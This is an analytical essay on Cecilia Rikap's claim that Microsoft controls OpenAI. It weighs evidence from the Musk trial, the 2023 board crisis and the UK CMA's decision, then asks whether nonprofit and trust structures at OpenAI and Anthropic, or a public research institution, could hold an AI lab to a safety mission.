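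The trial ended without a ruling on any of this, so the verdict neither supports nor refutes Rikap. Musk had accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI to betray its charitable purpose. Dechert (2026), Microsoft's law firm, announced that on 18 May 2026 the jury unanimously found that his claims came too late, and the judge dismissed them all, including the one against Microsoft. In Bloomberg Government's *Musk-OpenAI Trial Previews How Antitrust Will Steer AI's Future* (2026), the law professor Prasad Krishnamurthy also attributes the result to the statute of limitations. The exhibits are more useful, though Musk's side chose many of them to make Microsoft look powerful.

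### The best reply on Rikap's behalf

Rikap could answer that Microsoft did not need advance notice or a vote to have control, because OpenAI depended on it. The directors were able to fire Altman, but they had to reverse the decision within days. On this view, their failure to ask Microsoft first shows only that they had misjudged how much OpenAI depended on it.

The reply is strongest on why the staff's threat was believable. Google could have offered many of them jobs, but it had no right to use OpenAI's models. Microsoft had a licence to the technology, the supercomputers it ran on, and enough money to replace the employees' shares, so the staff could have continued much the same work there. OpenAI's board had helped put Microsoft in this position. Shivon Zilis, a director until 2023, testified that she had voted for that year's agreement, which gave Microsoft greater rights to OpenAI's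 intellectual property.

This is a good explanation of why the board lost, and it implies that Microsoft's role was much more than an accident. It also shows that Microsoft could make some decisions ruinous for OpenAI. It does not show that Microsoft could tell OpenAI what to do when the staff did not want to leave, as is the case with most decisions. Microsoft had also begun to depend on OpenAI before the crisis. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft had been "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", and he had written in April 2022 that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft.

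### Whether one crisis can show control since 2019

The 2023 crisis can show that Microsoft had held power for years only if the conditions that made that power effective had also existed for years, and several had not. In 2019 OpenAI had no commercial product or $86 billion valuation, and Microsoft had not built the later supercomputers or signed the 2023 agreement. It is hard to know whether the staff would have rebelled if the board had dismissed Altman in 2019, or whether Microsoft would have wanted to hire them. Microsoft's executives had been sceptical of OpenAI in 2018, when Scott complained that it was treating Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI.

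Other evidence goes back further. Microsoft's effective veto over major decisions dates from 2019. Murati testified that in 2022 the goal people at OpenAI mentioned most was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman had told her they had to reach it to keep Microsoft's investments coming. OpenAI expanded its sales operation in response. The revenue goal is better evidence for Rikap than the board crisis, because an investor's demand changed what the company worked on. It shows that by 2022 Microsoft was steering OpenAI on one matter, through money that OpenAI wanted and could in principle have refused.

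### What the UK regulator decided

The CMA opened its investigation on 8 December 2023 because of Microsoft's "potentially important role" in bringing Altman back, and closed it on 5 March 2025. UK merger law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to determine that policy in practice, and the highest is a legal controlling interest. *Open and shut*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, explains that moving up a level can count as a new merger even if the investor buys nothing more. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence since 2019, and it was too late for the CMA to review that. The CMA had to decide whether Microsoft had since moved up to de facto control.

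The CMA decided that Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. It found "a high degree of material influence", which Microsoft used to align OpenAI's plans with its own commercial aims. OpenAI had initially told the regulator that Microsoft lacked even material influence, but in September 2024 it described Microsoft's hold over five "critical inputs" and gave examples of how Microsoft had used that hold. By then OpenAI was planning a restructuring that needed Microsoft's approval, so it had reason to complain. In one example from early 2023, OpenAI consulted Microsoft about working with a software company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration never happened. But OpenAI also found new investors, made a deal with Apple, and launched a version of ChatGPT for businesses that competed for Microsoft's customers.

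The CMA described Microsoft's role in the crisis as that of "an influential actor, rather than a driver". Microsoft had very little direct contact with the directors after the firing and dealt mostly with Altman and his executives. They consulted it about the new board, but its role "was not decisive". The CMA had read internal documents from both companies, so its judgement is the most careful available, but it blacked out so much of the published text that outsiders cannot check all of the reasoning. The campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the government's push for economic growth had left the regulator "defanged", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal*.

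Rikap could not dismiss the decision as legal formalism, because the CMA looked beyond votes and board seats to OpenAI's dependence on Microsoft for money and computing, much as she does. But the CMA asked only who determined OpenAI's commercial policy in early 2025, after Microsoft had loosened its exclusive hold on OpenAI's computing, and it relied partly on that change. It made no formal finding on whether Microsoft had de facto control earlier, such as in November 2023. It also did not treat Microsoft's share of OpenAI's gains as a sign of control, whereas for Rikap taking part of the gains is half of what control means.

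Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "satellite" means. The word could mean a company whose largest backer can press it hard, profit from its growth and make certain decisions too damaging to keep. The CMA's phrase "high degree of material influence" comes close to describing such a company, and Microsoft admits to material influence from 2019. The word could also mean a company that another company directs, but the CMA looked for such direction in the two companies' own files and did not find it.

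## What her account implies for nonprofit and safety-oriented governance

OpenAI's directors had a legal duty to put the nonprofit's mission ahead of profit, but in November 2023 they could not sustain their most important decision. Scepticism about whether boards of this kind can keep an AI company to a safety mission is an inference from Rikap's account. She does not appear to have made any direct statement, in English or Spanish, about nonprofit boards, safety missions or existential risk (the risk that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects).

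### What Rikap says about nonprofits and regulation

Rikap comes closest to discussing nonprofit and safety-oriented governance in the 2024 Common Wealth report, where she links OpenAI's capped-profit structure to Microsoft's first investment. She adds that the change led some researchers to leave and found Anthropic, "a start-up now backed by Google", but does not say what they objected to. She does not criticize the nonprofit form. In *Reclaiming Digital Sovereignty*, Rikap, Durand and colleagues (2024) call for nonprofit international consortia to supply computing in place of the big clouds.

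Rikap says much more about regulation, and her main complaint is that governments regulate what people do with AI but not who makes it or who profits. In Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), she argues that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mainly restricted harmful uses, which was what the large tech companies had lobbied for once they thought regulation was inevitable. She thinks the EU's AI Act is stricter on them because it also imposes duties on makers of general-purpose models. But Microsoft and OpenAI can afford to comply more easily than a small developer can. She would make companies disclose their training data. In *Antitrust Policy and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she also asks competition authorities to track who ends up owning knowledge that many organisations produced together.

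Rikap correctly writes, "Regulating the technology is not regulating its monopolisation". But she understates the value of safety rules when she says that the debate about how AI is used "diverts public attention" from who controls it. A law that barred companies from releasing any model that failed certain tests would bind the lab whatever its cloud provider wanted. Directors hoping to delay a release could point to the law instead of relying on their own authority. Such rules would help most where her account suggests that boards are weak.

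### From her account to a claim about boards

Rikap's account implies that a company's legal form does not protect its mission by itself. The mission binds the company only if the board can refuse the company's funder and supplier, and a lab that rents its computing cannot easily do that.

The premise about refusal matters only when the mission and the supplier's interests conflict, and often they don't. Microsoft had little reason to object to the months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4, since it was going to sell the model too. The premise is also too narrow. In November 2023 Microsoft had not asked the directors for anything they needed to refuse. The directors lost because OpenAI's staff and Microsoft both opposed a decision they had made on their own initiative. A better version is that a mission binds only if the board can carry out its decisions even when people the company cannot do without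 oppose them.

The premise about rented computing is mostly right. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut it off from its servers, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review. Rikap goes further and writes that no existing organisation can afford to build advanced models without technology controlled by Amazon, Microsoft or Google. This is true of start-ups and universities, but too strong as a general claim. Musk's company xAI opened its own data centre in Memphis in 2024, and Meta trains its models on its own machines, though both had billions to spend and bought chips from Nvidia.

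Still, a board can make many safety decisions, such as delaying a release, without anything new from a supplier. But the company must keep paying for the computing it has already ordered, and OpenAI has promised Microsoft alone another $250 billion. A long delay would cut OpenAI's revenue while the bills kept coming. Large commitments can therefore make caution unaffordable even if no supplier demands anything. Rikap does not make this argument, but it fits her view that a cloud company can limit its customers' choices without dictating them, and this form of dependence seems the most worrying for a safety-minded board.

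The conclusion holds only with the words "by itself", because OpenAI's legal form did have effects. In December 2024 the company announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. It dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. They had authority over the plan because OpenAI was a charity, regardless of who owned the servers.

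### Staff and suppliers with a share in the profits

The Harvard chapter reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument, which starts from "amoral drift", the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for how public companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers shareholders a high price for a company because it plans to make more money by polluting. Each shareholder's vote is too small to decide the outcome, so even those who dislike pollution feel little responsibility and sell. Directors who want to keep control expect this and choose the dirtier, more profitable strategy themselves.

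OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures to resist that kind of shareholder pressure. But they also gave equity, or rights to future profits, to employees and cloud suppliers, because start-ups have little else to pay with. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". Salaried employees and suppliers awaiting payment normally prefer a stable company to a risky one, but a large share of future profits reverses that preference. Unlike ordinary shareholders, these groups can also cripple the company by leaving. In the chapter's account of November 2023, which is presented as partly speculative, employees and Microsoft together left the board little choice.

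This fits the evidence from the crisis better than Rikap's version, which leaves out the staff. The chapter's remedies are less convincing. One is to give employees more shares if an outside body judges that the company has met safety goals. Another is a bond that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, diluting everyone else's holdings. The chapter acknowledges that safety is hard to measure, that some dangers may appear long after a three-year bonus has paid out, and that few investors would buy such bonds. Rikap's work points to a further difficulty with paying a cloud company entirely in cash, which would remove its interest in the lab's profits but leave it able to switch off the servers.

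Defenders of mission-based structures can point to Europe, where foundations own or control many successful companies. Research reviewed in the chapter finds that these companies do relatively well financially and that foundation ownership can protect a long-term purpose. Such ownership seems to work better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers. The Novo Nordisk Foundation, which holds about three-quarters of the votes in the Danish drug maker, replaced most of the company's board in November 2025, which shows that a foundation's legal powers can be effective. But Novo Nordisk makes its own products in its own factories, and its staff could not have moved to a supplier and carried on with the same work.

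### OpenAI's foundation since October 2025

OpenAI's restructuring left its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in formal control of a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The Foundation received about 26 per cent of the shares, but its control comes from a separate right to appoint and remove all of the company's directors.

The attorneys general, Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California, agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for several commitments. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The Foundation's safety committee can require the company to reduce risks and can stop it from releasing a model. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to ensure that at least one other Foundation director did not sit on it either. OpenAI must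 give Delaware advance notice of major governance changes.

On paper, this is a stronger safety arrangement than the one in 2023. The old board's most obvious power was to dismiss the chief executive, and using it threatened the whole company and united the staff against the board. Stopping one release is a smaller step that employees could accept, and it doesn't require a supplier's consent.

The weakness is that nearly the same people govern both bodies. When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except the safety committee's chair also sat on the company's board, whereas foundation-owned companies seem to benefit from distance between the two. Enforcement is limited too, because normally only a charity's own directors and the state attorney general can sue to make it keep to its purpose. The attorneys general are elected officials with many other duties, and they would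 have to notice a failure before acting on it.

None of the conditions reduces what OpenAI owes its suppliers, so the inference from Rikap's account still applies, though less strongly than in 2023. The committee could probably stop a dangerous model for a few weeks, but it is much less certain that it would do so for a year while OpenAI has hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts to pay for.

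### Anthropic, with several suppliers

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but no charity controls it. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of its directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The Harvard chapter expresses doubt that terms this short can give trustees the sense of ownership that makes other foundations effective. It also notes an oddity in who can enforce the trust's terms. According to Anthropic's lawyers, the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue the trustees. Shareholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but they have no reason to sue trustees who let the company take profitable risks.

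The trust offers little protection against pressure from the staff. If the directors it chose dismissed a popular chief executive, employees could threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. The trust also does nothing to reduce the need for computing power. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* explains that this need drove both OpenAI and Anthropic into partnerships with cloud companies.

Anthropic has spread that dependence more widely than OpenAI did in its early years. Amazon and Google have both invested billions in Anthropic and supply it with computing, and in November 2025 it agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, which also promised to invest. If one of them made an unacceptable demand, Anthropic could move some of its work to the others, but not quickly, because each uses different chips. The CMA found in November 2024 that Google had not gained even material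 influence over Anthropic, whereas Microsoft admits that it has had material influence over OpenAI.

Having several suppliers weakens the inference because it makes it much harder for any one of them to direct the company. Rikap might answer that the three cloud giants form a group, but she gives no example of the three jointly pressing a lab to change a decision, and they compete hard for Anthropic's business.

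Anthropic's suppliers and investors share an interest in the company continuing to buy more computing power. If its directors decided that safety required training fewer or smaller models, every supplier would lose sales and every investor would probably lose money. Having several suppliers therefore makes it easier for Anthropic to refuse a particular demand, but it doesn't make it easier to stop growing, as a serious safety mission might require.

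### A public research institution

Some AI company leaders share part of Rikap's concern. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *I'm deeply uncomfortable* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is uneasy about AI leaders, himself included, deciding the technology's future. Altman has warned about control ending up in too few hands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), and has proposed giving the US government 5 per cent of OpenAI. Rikap calls that "an extremely small stake", though by her own argument even a much larger one would not guarantee control.

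Her alternative is a new public institution, ideally international, that would build foundation models without having to make a profit. She says it would need a clear purpose, enough processing power, access to public datasets, adequate pay, and peers, meaning hundreds of experienced researchers working together rather than small groups of students under one professor. Pay matters because the institution would have to win people back from the tech companies, and she accepts that this might mean raising academic salaries generally.

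Processing power is the hardest of the five to secure. If the institution rented its computing from Amazon, it would depend on Amazon much as OpenAI depended on Microsoft. Rikap therefore also wants governments to build an alternative to the commercial cloud, which makes the proposal far more expensive. She notes that the £300 million Britain had committed to its public AI computing facility was about half of what Google was spending on each data centre in 2022. The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2025) writes about gaining from AI "without risky investment in large foundational models", which would mean using other people's models and accepting the dependence Rikap wants to end.

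Rikap would fund the institution with a tax on the large tech companies, which governments would levy together. She says the tax would only partly make up for what the companies take. She also acknowledges an obstacle, which is that President Trump threatened in June 2026 to impose tariffs of 100 per cent if the EU agreed on a common digital tax. The plan needs rich countries that are willing to risk a trade war, and she does not estimate how much the institution would cost or how much the tax would raise.

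Political control raises the same problem as corporate control, because a public laboratory's directors also need to be able to refuse their funder, and a government can cut a budget as easily as a cloud company can withdraw credits. Rikap replies that control should be democratic and international. If several governments paid, no single one could easily dictate to the laboratory, just as no single supplier can easily dictate to Anthropic. But the World Health Organization, which she suggests as a guardian of health data, had to cut staff and programmes after its largest funder, the United States, decided to leave. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that promotes democracy, observes that the EU's current plans for technological sovereignty focus mostly on strategic strength and less on how to govern the systems. Rikap wants the opposite emphasis, but she doesn't explain who would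 appoint the institution's directors or could dismiss them.

She says even less about safety. Pryor, in *What happens when digital competition policy meets AI?*, worries that badly designed competition measures could undermine the safe development of advanced AI. A public institution might also undermine it, by adding another developer to the race or by publishing models that criminals could misuse. Rikap wants the institution to consider the environmental, social and cultural effects of its models, but she does not mention misuse or loss of control over AI. The institution would have no profit motive to release a model too early, but governments that had paid billions for the model could push for an early release to show voters a result.
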